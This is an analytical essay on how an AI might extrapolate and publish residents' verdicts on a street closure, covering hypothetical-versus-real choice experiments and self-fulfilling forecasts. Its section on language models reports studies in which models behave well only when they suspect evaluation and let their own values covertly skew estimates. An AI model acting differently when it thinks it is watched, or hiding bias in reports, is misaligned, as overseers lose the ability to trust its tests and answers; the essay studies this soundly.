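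In a large election, q is the chance that one vote decides the result, and it is so small that nearly every voter is like someone whose envelope will almost certainly be shredded. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) argued from a model and laboratory experiments that such elections favour the option voters consider morally superior, even when most eligible voters would prefer another. Voters who get some satisfaction from acting ethically are more willing to vote for that option when their vote is unlikely to matter. They also make up a larger share of those who vote as q falls, because people who care only about the outcome have less reason to turn out.

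Suppose closure would cost a resident €20 in lost convenience, and declaring for clean air is worth €1 to them. They will vote for closure whenever their chance of deciding the result, q, is below 5 percent, because the expected loss, €20 × q, is then less than €1. Ten thousand such residents would all vote for closure, even though each of them would keep the cars if deciding alone.

This is a problem for the ballot the council was considering, because telling the idealized residents that the AI will carry out the majority's verdict makes the outcome real but barely changes the effect each resident can expect their own answer to have. If all of humanity's idealized selves voted, as in CEV, each would have practically no chance of deciding the outcome. An AI that extrapolates everybody at least avoids the problem of who turns out to vote. It could address the remaining problem by asking each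 resident what it should do if that resident's answer alone decided the outcome. This sets q at 1, but it asks people to rule over their neighbours instead of voting with them, which could make them cautious in a new way.

### Harm on paper and in the laboratory

Choices about money don't show how people choose when deciding whether to harm someone. In the usual thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards one person. Refusing to pull the lever is called the "deontological" choice, because it follows a rule against doing harm, and pulling it is called the "consequentialist" choice.

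For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a trolley problem with live mice. Each of 192 students entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No shock followed in either case. Of another 83 students who only read a description of the scene, 34 percent said they would leave the button alone, but only 16 percent of those in the room did so.

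Fewer people refused to act when the mice were real, although more should have if responsibility simply made people cautious. Bostyn and colleagues could only speculate about why. People may misjudge themselves because they have never been in such a situation, or they may use a hypothetical answer to signal their virtue.

The students had also rated the choices in ten written dilemmas. Those whose ratings were more consequentialist were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version. The ratings did not predict who pressed it in the room, but they did predict how quickly people pressed it and how much doubt and discomfort people reported.

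The design has weaknesses. The hypothetical group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, while the other group entered the room one or two weeks later. That difference alone could make the hypothetical answers look more consistent with their earlier ones. The students in the room also put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent on average, so they did not fully believe their choice would have real consequences. Plunkett and Greene (2019) criticised the interpretation of the data but agreed with the study's most general conclusion, that hypothetical judgements cannot replace the study of real decisions.

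Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that it wasn't the first comparison of its kind either. In one of their earlier experiments, people could divert meals from some children in an orphanage to others, and what they did matched what other people judged to be right.

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) put human lives at stake through a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation already set aside for one state would save one life there on average. Participants could move a lever to redirect it to another state, where the experimenters would triple it and it would save three. In the real condition, each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect. When the choice was hypothetical, 21 percent refused to redirect the donation, compared with 24 percent when it was real. This difference was not significant,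 and the sample of 548 people, mostly students, was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

The researchers also tested whether a 10 percent chance was too small to feel real, using a choice between saving a life through the same charity and taking money for oneself. When the alternative was €100, 71 percent of 56 people said they would save the life if the question was hypothetical, compared with 48 percent of 178 people whose choice had an 8 to 10 percent chance of taking effect. So a small chance was enough to change behaviour once people's own money was involved. The hypothetical group was small and was recruited later, but the gap appeared at every amount above €10.

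| Choice | Study | Imagined, in percent | Real, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let five mice take a shock instead of redirecting it to one | Bostyn and colleagues | 34 | 16 |
| Let three patients die instead of withdrawing treatment that would save one | Bénabou and colleagues | 21 | 24 |
| Save a life instead of taking €100 | Bénabou and colleagues | 71 | 48 |

The last row is consistent with an earlier experiment, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012), in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it.

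Later studies found that people's hypothetical answers partly predict what they will do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether two people in the room would get a real, painful shock or a third person would get it instead. Answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn called the connection "only very modest" in a popular account, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their earlier answers helped predict their decisions. However, a dollar is a small stake, and a correlation does not show whether people's choices shift overall when the consequences become real.

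The participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same choice a second time after watching the first shocks. About a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Switching did not necessarily mean they regretted their first decision, because carrying it out had given some people a claim to be spared next time. An AI that enacts one verdict after another will face similar claims, for instance when the shopkeepers who lost trade from the first street closure ask someone else to bear the burden of the next.

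### Language models that suspect a test

An AI may extrapolate what residents would choose by having a language model reason and answer as an idealized resident would. The model's own reaction to the situation could then affect the verdict. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than deployed for ordinary use.

Models have some ability to tell tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each of the six models would tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and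 colleagues identified cues that give a test away, including specialised terminology, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. The briefing for an idealized resident could easily contain all of these.

Researchers have found it harder to establish whether this awareness changes what models do. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites experiments in which models acted in line with human values when they thought they were being evaluated, but not when they thought they were deployed. In the paper's own experiment, researchers gave models criminal instructions, then asked four of them, ten times each, whether they were in an evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 always concluded that it was. GPT 5.2 did so seven times, was unsure three times, and refused the instructions regardless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 mostly refused to engage. But the transcripts showed that models treated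 the question itself as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not tell whether the good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

Adding detail to make a scenario more realistic also changes the task. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares the risks that models take in abstract choices between payoffs with those they take in detailed situations, such as choosing between an experimental drought-resistant crop and a traditional one. A sensible adviser might take a risk with points that it would not take with a harvest. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios, and a difference there could also come from the detail. For an extrapolation, a cleaner test would be to run the same simulated resident twice and change only the sentence about whether the AI will act on the answer. A model, unlike a human participant,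 can make the second choice without remembering the first.

A model may also change its answer because of what the answer will affect. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to estimate a quantity and adds a note that one cause benefits if the answer is above a threshold and another if it is below. Swapping the causes should not change an honest estimate. The study reports that models' values influence their answers without the models saying so. To test how much this depends on the wording, it tries eleven versions on four models, with 180 answers from each model to each version.

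The forecast of the residents' vote has this structure, because the barriers go up if the estimate is above 50 percent. A model biased toward quiet streets could raise an estimate of 49 percent to 51. One remedy is to hide the consequences from the model, but then it can't simulate residents who know that their answers will count. A partial solution is to have the model simulate residents one at a time and leave the counting to an ordinary program. No single estimate then decides the outcome, although a slight bias in every simulated resident would still add up.

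### What a designer can infer

The direction of the shift depends mostly on who bears the consequences. When people must give up something of their own to do the admirable thing, they do less of it as the choice becomes more real, as the studies of payments, donations and the €100 offer all found. When the consequences fall only on others, the evidence shows no consistent shift. The students with the mice became more willing to intervene, while the people deciding about patients hardly changed. A designer therefore can't correct a survey with a general adjustment, such as subtracting eight points, and would have to ask the ballot question itself.

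It is also unclear whether an idealized self would treat the money it spends as its own. In the experiments with money, the person who chose also paid. An idealized resident does not drive, pay taxes or run a shop, so the actual resident bears the costs of its decisions. If the idealized resident treats those costs as its own, the shift should resemble the one in the experiments. If not, it may be as generous in a binding ballot as people are in a survey. Railton's adviser, who answers as if in the actual person's position, would be more likely to treat the costs as its own.

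Better information should close part of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that hypothetical bias is smaller when researchers warn respondents about it, ask them how certain they are, or make the survey consequential. In a later analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, they found that the warning works better when combined with a reminder of people's budgets and other things they could buy. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that the size of the bias also depends on how familiar the task is. An idealized self would know its budget, its options and its own tendency to exaggerate, so it should show less of this bias.

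The rest of the gap need not be a mistake. Someone who gives more because the envelope will probably go to the shredder may understand the situation perfectly, and further reflection would not give them a reason to change. There is little evidence on how reflection affects these choices. Dickinson found that people who score higher on a test of reflective thinking make more consequentialist choices in both hypothetical and real dilemmas, but in the mouse study, how much people enjoyed hard thinking did not predict whether they pressed the button. Both results compare different people, so they don't show much about how a month of thought would affect any one person's choices.

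A real choice can misrepresent what someone values, even though people pay more attention when something depends on them and have less room to flatter themselves. The students with the mice had 20 seconds to decide, and the €100 was a temptation as well as what saving a life would cost them. Someone who says they would save the life and then takes the money may have misjudged what they value, or may have acted against it.

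Which answer should count depends on what the verdict is for. A council that wants authority to act needs the answer given on the ballot. For the part of CEV that concerns the people we wish we were, the hypothetical answer may be better evidence. When the two answers differ, the AI could show both to the idealized resident and ask which one they endorse. A resident who still could not choose would be muddled in Yudkowsky's sense.

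## Finding a forecast that stays true after publication: Simon's election argument

Suppose the council decides that the ballot answer is the one that counts. The AI finds that 54 percent of residents would vote for closure if they heard no forecast, and the council wants to publish a figure. If it publishes 54 percent and residents react to it, the figure will probably be wrong. Some other figure might be right even after everyone has read it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, worked out the conditions under which such a figure must exist.

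### Intended vote, forecast and actual vote

Simon's paper was about election polls. Perdomo notes that Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The argument involves three numbers. The first is the intended vote, which is the share a side would get if nobody published a forecast. Here it is 54 percent. The other two are, as before, the published forecast p and the actual vote R(p) after people have read the forecast.

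A forecast has a bandwagon effect if it draws voters towards the side it shows ahead, and an underdog effect if it drives them away from that side. R can be graphed with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the actual vote on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 percent. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the graph is a flat line at 54. A bandwagon effect makes the line slope upwards, because a higher forecast brings in more votes, and an underdog effect makes it slope downwards. The vote equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast comes true wherever the graph of R meets that diagonal.

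Suppose, as before, that the reaction is a straight line:

R(p) = 0.54 + k(p − 0.5).

Here k is the number of points closure gains for each point of forecast above 50 percent. It was −1.5 in the earlier examples. A bandwagon effect makes k positive and an underdog effect makes it negative. Simon's result doesn't depend on the line being straight.

### Why the curve must meet the diagonal

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil. Mark a point on the left edge of the square for the vote that follows a forecast of 0, and a point on the right edge for the vote that follows a forecast of 100 percent. Then try to connect them without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. It can't be done, because the left edge lies above the diagonal and the right edge lies below it. (If one of the points is in a corner, it is on the diagonal already.)

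A forecast of 0 percent can't be too high, because no vote share is lower than 0, and a forecast of 100 percent can't be too low. Unless one of these is exactly right, the forecast goes from too low to too high as it rises from 0 to 100 percent. If the vote share never jumps as the forecast changes, some forecast in between must be exactly right.

In symbols, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the vote exceeds the forecast. Then

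g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

If R is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere. Call that point p\*. Since g(p\*) = 0, we have R(p\*) = p\*, so p\* is a self-consistent forecast.

Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once. For a single vote share, the intermediate value theorem is enough.

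The proof doesn't show how many such forecasts there are. An underdog effect allows only one, because R falls while the diagonal rises, so the two lines can't meet twice. A strong bandwagon effect allows several. For example, if k is 1.5 and the vote is kept between 0 and 100 percent, forecasts of 0, 42 and 100 percent would each come true if published. As with Merton's bank, an AI could then decide who wins by choosing which forecast to publish, and still be right.

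The proof also suggests a way to find the forecast. Suppose there is an underdog effect with k = −0.4. A forecast of 50 percent would produce a vote of 54, so it is too low. A forecast of 60 would produce a vote of 50, so it is too high. The right forecast lies between them. The midpoint, 55, would produce 52 and is too high, and the next midpoint, 52.5, would produce 53 and is too low. Each step halves the range, so ten steps shrink it from ten points to about a hundredth of a point. Unlike Morgenstern's successive corrections, this search is sure to settle. The AI can run it before publishing anything, provided it knows how the residents would vote on hearing each figure.

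### A forecast that comes true and changes the decision

For the straight-line reaction, simple algebra gives the answer directly. Setting p = R(p) and solving for p gives

p\* = 0.5 + 0.04 / (1 − k).

| Reaction | k | Vote if the AI publishes 54, in percent | Forecast that comes true, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog | −0.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| None | 0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Bandwagon | 0.4 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

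In the bandwagon case, announcing the private lead of 4 points adds another 1.6 points. Announcing those 1.6 points adds another 0.64, and so on. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, suggested treating such reactions to reactions as a power series. In his example, a president predicts a fall in the stock market. Some investors sell because they believe the president, others because they expect the believers to sell, and others because they expect that second group to sell. For the city, the series 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … adds up to 6.7 points, which gives the 56.7 percent in the table. An infinite regress can therefore have a finite total, but only if each reaction is smaller than the one before.

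Now suppose the AI puts up the barriers only if support is above 55 percent. If it keeps its forecast private, support is 54 percent and the streets stay open. If it instead publishes a forecast of 56.7 percent, the bandwagon effect raises the vote for closure to 56.7 percent, and the barriers go up. Publication alone changes the outcome, since nobody has lied or made a mistake and no resident has learned anything new about traffic.

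A smaller effect would have been enough, because the correct public forecast is above 55 percent whenever k is greater than 0.2. At that level, every five points of forecast lead add more than one point of votes. An underdog effect can do the opposite. If private support were 56 percent and k were −0.4, the self-consistent forecast would be 54.3 percent, and publishing it would keep the barriers down. If the threshold were 50 percent, neither reaction would change the decision, because this formula can widen or narrow a lead but can't reverse it when k is below 1.

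So a correct forecast can still have changed the decision. Anyone who checked the AI's record would find that it predicted 56.7 percent for closure and that 56.7 percent voted that way. To see the forecast's effect, they would also need the 54 percent figure that the AI never published. Palacio-Vera reaches a more extreme result in a model where everyone is a "tracker", someone who does what they expect most others to do. If all the trackers fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not, because the announcement creates the behaviour it describes.

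A specification such as "act if support is above 55 percent" must therefore say whether support means what residents would say without a forecast or what they say after reading one. The extra 2.7 points are arguably real support, since some of those residents may have wanted closure only if most of their neighbours did, and the forecast gave them information they needed. Others may just like to be on the winning side. The total doesn't show how many residents are in each group, so the AI would have to ask them why they changed their minds. At a minimum, it should calculate both figures before publishing either. The choice between them affects the decision only if they fall on different sides of the threshold, and the council should know whether they do before it picks one.

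It also matters what exactly people react to. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a self-fulfilling forecast of an event's probability as "drift". The new probability is

αp + (1 − α)b,

where b is the probability before anyone published a forecast and α measures how strongly the forecast p pulls the outcome towards itself. Suppose that b is 54 percent and α is 0.4. A forecast of 60 percent moves the probability to 56.4, but a forecast of 54 leaves it at 54. The private figure is therefore also the correct public one. In the city's bandwagon it isn't, because residents there react to which side is ahead and not to the figure itself. Both reactions are self-fulfilling in the ordinary sense, but only the one in the city can make a correct forecast change the decision.

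The same paper also describes "reversion", in which an extreme forecast makes the result less predictable. For example, a forecast of near-certain victory in an election may lead the favourite's supporters to stay at home. In the paper's formula, announcing a probability p moves the true probability towards one half by a fraction 4(p − 0.5)² of the distance. If the favourite's private chance of winning is 90 percent, announcing 90 cuts it to about 64. A forecast of about 78 percent would come true. The favourite is still likely to win, but an AI that required 80 percent confidence before acting would act on the private 90 percent and not on the public 78.

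### Votes come in whole numbers

The pencil argument requires R to have no gaps, but votes are counted in whole numbers. Karl Aubert, a Norwegian mathematician, objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables for them. He also didn't think mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. And he thought the proof was redundant, since experience already shows that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

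Aubert distrusted mathematical social science more generally. In the introduction to his 1984 paper on "spurious" modelling, reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he complained that in many academic circles "there is no better way to impress or silence a colleague" than to cite a deep theorem. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection about whole numbers in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, after the reviewer Steven Durlauf dismissed it. Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

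Barrow is right that the theorem does not apply directly. If the only voter always does the opposite of the forecast, the vote share can only be 0 or 100 percent, and each forecast produces the other result. But this doesn't weaken Simon's conclusion much for a whole city, because a similar argument works with whole numbers.

Suppose N residents vote, and let v(n) be the number who vote for closure when the AI announces n votes. Suppose the AI announces the largest n for which v(n) is at least n. Such an n exists because v(0) is at least 0. If n equals N, everyone votes for closure and the forecast is exactly right. If n is smaller, v(n + 1) is a whole number less than n + 1, so it is at most n. The forecast's error, v(n) − n, is therefore at most v(n) − v(n + 1), which is the number of votes closure loses when the AI announces n + 1 votes instead of n.

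Suppose that, in a city of 100,000 voters, raising the published forecast by one vote never reduces support for closure by more than 20 votes. Then some forecast is right to within 20 votes, or a fiftieth of a percentage point. That error is negligible for a poll, though it could matter if the vote were that close to the threshold. The argument also shows that only sudden losses of support can rule out an accurate forecast. Even if raising the forecast by one vote gained closure 10,000 votes at some point, some forecast would still be right or nearly right.

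Simon defended the proof against Aubert, and on the question of whole numbers, his side has the better case. The complaint that mathematics can't establish social facts is partly right, but it applies to a stronger claim than the theorem makes. The theorem shows only that a correct public forecast exists if reactions are continuous. Finding out whether residents do react that way requires studying them. The theorem does refute the claim that a reaction to a forecast must falsify it, because that claim was supposed to follow from logic alone.

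The proof is needed even if past forecasts have come true. They may have done so because hardly anyone reacted to them, and such cases are weak evidence about a population that reacts strongly. There is also no record of past successes for an AI that announces what people would want after a month's reflection and then enacts it.

### Reactions that jump

A more serious doubt is whether people react smoothly. In a passage that Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani held in 1954 that the theorem's conditions were "normally fulfilled" in the world that social scientists study, and that they were sufficient but not necessary for a correct public forecast. The sociologist Richard Henshel disagreed about how common these conditions are. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, write that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics,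 but that some critics think continuous reactions conflict with what we know about social life and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. They cite Henshel's critique from social psychology, *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995). Simon returned to the subject two years later in the same journal, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

Palacio-Vera's model helps to show when each side would be right. In the model, a very large number of people each make a yes-or-no choice. Each person has a critical level, and changes sides when the share of others they expect to cooperate passes it. One resident might turn against closure when the forecast reaches 53 percent, another at 58 and a third at 71. Each person's choice changes abruptly, but if the critical levels are well spread out, raising the forecast slightly changes only a few votes, so the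 total moves almost smoothly.

The total jumps if many people share the same critical level. In elections, 50 percent is an obvious level for this, because the forecast winner changes there. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used this to construct a counterexample to Simon, in which some of a candidate's supporters change sides as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning. Suppose that 6 percent of the city's voters would do the same with closure. If the AI forecasts more than 50 percent for closure, 48 percent vote for it. If it forecasts 50 percent or less, 54 percent do, so no forecast comes true. The most accurate forecast is just above 50 percent, which is off by only about two points but has the wrong side winning.

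If only 3 percent changed sides, a forecast of 51 percent would come true. Scriven noted that the problem arises only if the group that switches is large enough to overturn the majority. The same example doesn't work for a bandwagon effect, although he thought it would. Suppose that another 6 percent of voters will back closure only if the AI forecasts that it will win. If 54 percent already favour closure, a forecast of 60 percent comes true. If only 46 percent do, a forecast of 46 percent comes true. An upward jump across the diagonal, the line where the result equals the forecast, always adds forecasts that come true, so it can't remove the last one.

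An AI that acts on a threshold can create a harmful jump of its own. In the bandwagon example, the AI acts above 55 percent and a forecast of 56.7 percent comes true. Suppose residents know the rule, and 5 percent of voters back closure only as long as the barriers seem unlikely to go up. These voters withdraw their support when the forecast passes 55. Every forecast up to 55 is now too low (55 produces a vote of 56), and every forecast above 55 is too high (56.7 produces 51.7). No forecast is self-consistent any longer, although residents respond to every other change in the forecast as smoothly as before.

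This is a good reason to take Henshel's doubt more seriously for an AI's verdict than for an opinion poll. Unlike a poll, an AI may have the power to put up barriers, and its rule for acting then gives all the residents the same figure to watch. The council could soften the jump by acting gradually, for example by closing one street at 52 percent support, three at 55 and the whole centre at 60. Each step would still cause a small jump, but fewer residents would be likely to desert at any one step.

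Scriven's main argument is more radical, because it also covers unpublished forecasts. It concerns a resident who wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong, knows everything the forecaster knows about her, and has time to work out what it implies before she votes. If the data implied that she would vote yes, she would discover this and vote no. So either the data contain an error or they imply nothing about her vote. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the forecaster and the resident can't both have enough time to finish. The forecaster has to work through her reasoning, which includes working through the forecaster's, so giving either of them more time increases the work the other must do. Scriven's conditions are also hard for ordinary residents to meet, since they couldn't reproduce an AI's forecast even if they had its data. An idealized resident with something like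 the unlimited computer in Christiano's proposal might come closer. Scriven added that a resident who met his conditions could defeat statistical forecasts too. If the forecaster says she will pick yes r percent of the time, she can pick it (100 − r) percent of the time, which makes the forecast wrong unless r is 50.

### When every announced verdict reverses itself

When the residents hear only which side will win, 49 percent back closure if told it will win and 53 percent if told it will lose, so neither announcement can come true. Simon's argument doesn't apply here because it requires intermediate forecasts, and the only possible forecasts are yes and no.

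A probability provides the missing middle. Let q be the announced probability that closure will win, and let r(q) be the actual probability after residents have heard it. If the AI says that closure is certain to win, it loses, so r(1) = 0. If the AI says that it is certain to lose, it wins, so r(0) = 1. Suppose that a less confident forecast provokes a weaker reaction, and that turnout leaves the result in some doubt. In the simplest case,

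r(q) = 1 − q.

The only solution of q = r(q) is then one half, so an AI that announces an even chance of closure will be correct. Simon's proof applies here with the chance of a yes in place of the share of the vote, and it shows that a solution exists for any continuous r.

The solution works only if the result is uncertain. If the AI could work out exactly how everyone would vote after hearing "one half", it would find that closure was certain to win or certain to lose, and one half would be the wrong probability. The better the AI predicts residents' votes, the less uncertainty remains. The AI then has to create uncertainty itself by making some choice at random.

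Perdomo also uses randomness to obtain forecasts that agree with outcomes on average. The procedure starts with a forecasting method that keeps its average error small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to forecasts, however abruptly, can't cause a larger average error than such an opponent could. The forecaster runs the method for many rounds, saves the rule used in each round, and then picks one of the saved rules at random for each new forecast. The guaranteed limit on the average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so making the limit ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

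In Scriven's example, the AI could forecast exactly 50 percent a third of the time and slightly more than 50 percent the rest of the time. After the first forecast 54 percent vote for closure, and after the second 48 percent do. The average vote is (54 + 48 + 48) / 3 = 50, which matches the average forecast, but each forecast is wrong. The forecasts hardly vary while the vote changes by six points, so the council learns almost nothing from them about any particular vote. A match on average might satisfy someone who audits thousands of forecasts, but it is not much use to a city that has to decide once whether to close its centre.

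An AI that must act also has to decide what to do with a forecast of one half. It could toss a coin and put up the barriers if it comes up heads, which would make its announcement that "closure has an even chance" true. But the one half comes from the way residents react to forecasts, so it doesn't measure how good closure is or how many people want it. The coin also stops helping once it comes up heads, because residents then know that the barriers are going up, and most of them oppose closure when they know that. Their opposition hardly matters when a decision is over at once, such as the choice of tonight's film, but people have to live with a closed city centre for years.

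The AI also cannot announce a probability and then act on whichever side it favours. Suppose that the reaction is weaker, so that r(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. The self-consistent probability of closure winning is then 56 percent. If the AI's rule is to act whenever the probability is above one half, residents who know the rule will take a forecast of 56 percent to mean that the barriers will go up. They will react as they would to a forecast of 100 percent, and the chance that closure wins will drop to 30 percent. The forecast of 56 percent is self-consistent only if the AI really leaves the matter to chance.

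Changing the options is often better than tossing a coin. Instead of leaving a full closure to chance, the council could close the centre on alternate weekends. Residents would know what was going to happen, so the result of a toss couldn't upset them, and their opinion of the half-closure could be an ordinary verdict that stays true after it is announced. The AI would have to check this, because residents might dislike the compromise more than either extreme. Some decisions can't be divided, such as whether to demolish a bridge.

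Where no compromise is available, the AI could act only on a yes that remains a yes after people know it will be carried out. Closure fails that test in this example, so the cars stay. This rule favours the status quo, and residents will have a fair complaint, since 53 percent of them want closure once they are told it has lost. The rule is easiest to defend when acting would be hard to undo and waiting would not. If waiting is the greater danger, as with a flood barrier that the city must build before winter, the same reasoning supports acting unless a no remains a no after people know it will be followed. The council should choose between these rules before it learns which answer each would favour. Either way, the AI should report that neither verdict held once it was announced. Yudkowsky's proposal to leave muddled questions pending and call a programmer fits this case better than tossing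 a coin.

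## Knowing enough to make the forecast: Grunberg and Modigliani's argument

Simon proved that some forecast will come true, but the AI still has to find out which one. The examples so far have assumed a response function R. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved a more general version of the result using a model of a market. Their model shows more clearly where R comes from and how much a forecaster must know to work it out.

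### A price forecast that growers read

The model concerns a typical commodity. Wheat is a convenient example because growers decide how much to sow months before they know the price. A forecaster publishes a predicted price, and the growers base their expectations partly on it. Those expectations determine the harvest, which determines the actual price.

Suppose that growers who expect a price of e euros a tonne harvest 50 + 0.25e thousand tonnes, and that a harvest of q thousand tonnes sells for 400 − 2q euros a tonne. These numbers are invented. If nobody publishes a forecast, growers expect last year's price of €240. They harvest 110 thousand tonnes, which sell for €180 a tonne, so €180 is the correct private prediction.

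If the forecaster publishes €180 and the growers believe it, they sow less. They harvest 95 thousand tonnes, and the price is €210. When growers fully believe a forecast p, their expectation e equals p, so

R(p) = 400 − 2 × (50 + 0.25p) = 300 − 0.5p.

The only solution of p = R(p) is €200. If the forecaster publishes this price, growers harvest 100 thousand tonnes and sell them at exactly €200.

The theorem requires the price to have finite lower and upper bounds and R to be continuous between them. In this market the price can't fall below zero, and nobody buys at €400. Simon's vote shares were automatically bounded, so it was easy to overlook how much the bounds matter. If the price always ended up €10 above the forecast, R(p) = p + 10 would be continuous, but no forecast would be right. If the price couldn't exceed €400, a forecast of €400 would come true.

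Palacio-Vera points out that expectations affect the equilibrium price itself in this model, whereas in ordinary supply-and-demand analysis they can affect only how the market reaches it. The correct forecast therefore depends on how much growers believe it. If their expectations move only halfway from €240 towards the published figure, the forecast that comes true is €192. The growers, who expected €216, are then disappointed even though the forecast was correct.

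### Forecasting several policies at once

An extrapolated verdict may cover many policies, and a forecast about one can change the vote on another. Suppose the council also asks about extra bus services. Without a forecast, 54 percent would vote for closure and 58 percent for the buses. Residents are readier to close the centre if they expect more buses, but they see less need for more buses if they expect empty streets to speed up the existing ones. Let x and y be the published forecasts for closure and buses, in percent. The votes are then

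closure: 54 + 0.4 × (y − 50)

buses: 58 − 0.5 × (x − 50).

If the AI publishes 54 and 58, the votes are 57.2 and 56, so both forecasts are wrong. The pair that comes true is 56 and 55. The AI can't find this pair by forecasting each policy separately, because the right figure for closure depends on the figure it publishes for the buses.

By Brouwer's theorem, such a pair exists whenever the reactions are continuous. The possible pairs of forecasts form a square, and the residents' reaction takes each point in the square to a point in the same square. Any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. The same is true for any bounded region that includes its edges and has no dents or holes. For example, if a map of a city lies on the ground in that city, some point on the map is directly above the place it represents, even if the map is crumpled. With three policies the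 possible forecasts form a cube, and with ten they form a ten-dimensional cube, but the theorem still applies.

Finding the point is harder with several policies than with one. With one policy, the AI could repeatedly halve the range, looking lower whenever a forecast was too high. With two, the closure forecast may be too high only because the bus forecast is wrong. An AI that tried every combination of whole percentages would test 101 forecasts for one policy, about ten thousand for two and more than 10²⁰ for ten. Knowing the form of R can make the point much easier to find, as in the bus example, where ordinary algebra gives the answer.

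The self-consistent forecast may also be useless. Suppose residents are choosing among three plans, and hearing that their plan is ahead moves them from pedestrian streets to trams, from trams to cycle lanes, or from cycle lanes to pedestrian streets. The only forecast that comes true could be a three-way tie, which leaves the council without a single plan to carry out.

### Why private prediction seemed the harder part

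Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions". They reasoned, in a passage Harel quotes, that anyone who can predict privately must know how people form their expectations, how new information changes those expectations, and how people act on them. A forecaster needs the same knowledge to work out R, so publication only makes the calculation longer. In the wheat market, the equations that give the private €180 also give the price that would follow any published forecast.

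This holds only for a forecaster who predicts from such equations. Another forecaster could reach €180 by inspecting the fields in June, estimating the harvest at 110 thousand tonnes and looking up the price buyers pay when the harvest is that size. The inspector's private prediction is just as good, but it doesn't show how growers would have sown if they had read a forecast in the spring. A pollster who asks people how they intend to vote is in the same position, as is an AI that has learned to reproduce people's answers without learning what would change them.

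### What the forecaster has to know

To publish a figure that comes true, the AI has to know several things about the residents.

- **The private outcome.** This is how they would vote if they heard no forecast, which is 54 percent for closure in the running example.
- **The response function.** The AI strictly needs R only at the figure it publishes, but it can't tell which figure that should be without knowing R over a wider range.
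- **How far they will believe the forecast.** This is really part of R, but it can change overnight while everything else stays the same.

A mistake about belief is easy to make. Suppose the AI knows that private support is 54 percent and that residents who fully believe a forecast give closure 0.4 points for every point of forecast lead above 50. It assumes full belief and publishes 56.7 percent. But residents believe it only halfway, and act as though it had announced half that lead. The vote for closure is

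54 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6.7 ≈ 55.3 percent.

| How far residents believe the forecast | Vote if the AI publishes 56.7, in percent | Forecast that comes true, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Halfway | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Fully | 56.7 | 56.7 |

A miss of 1.4 points would pass for ordinary polling error, but it changes the outcome if the council puts up the barriers only when support is above 55 percent. An AI that had known how sceptical the residents were would have published a forecast of 55.0 percent, exactly 55 percent would have voted for closure, and the streets would have stayed open. The wrong forecast closes them, and an auditor would see nothing odd because both the forecast and the vote were above the threshold.

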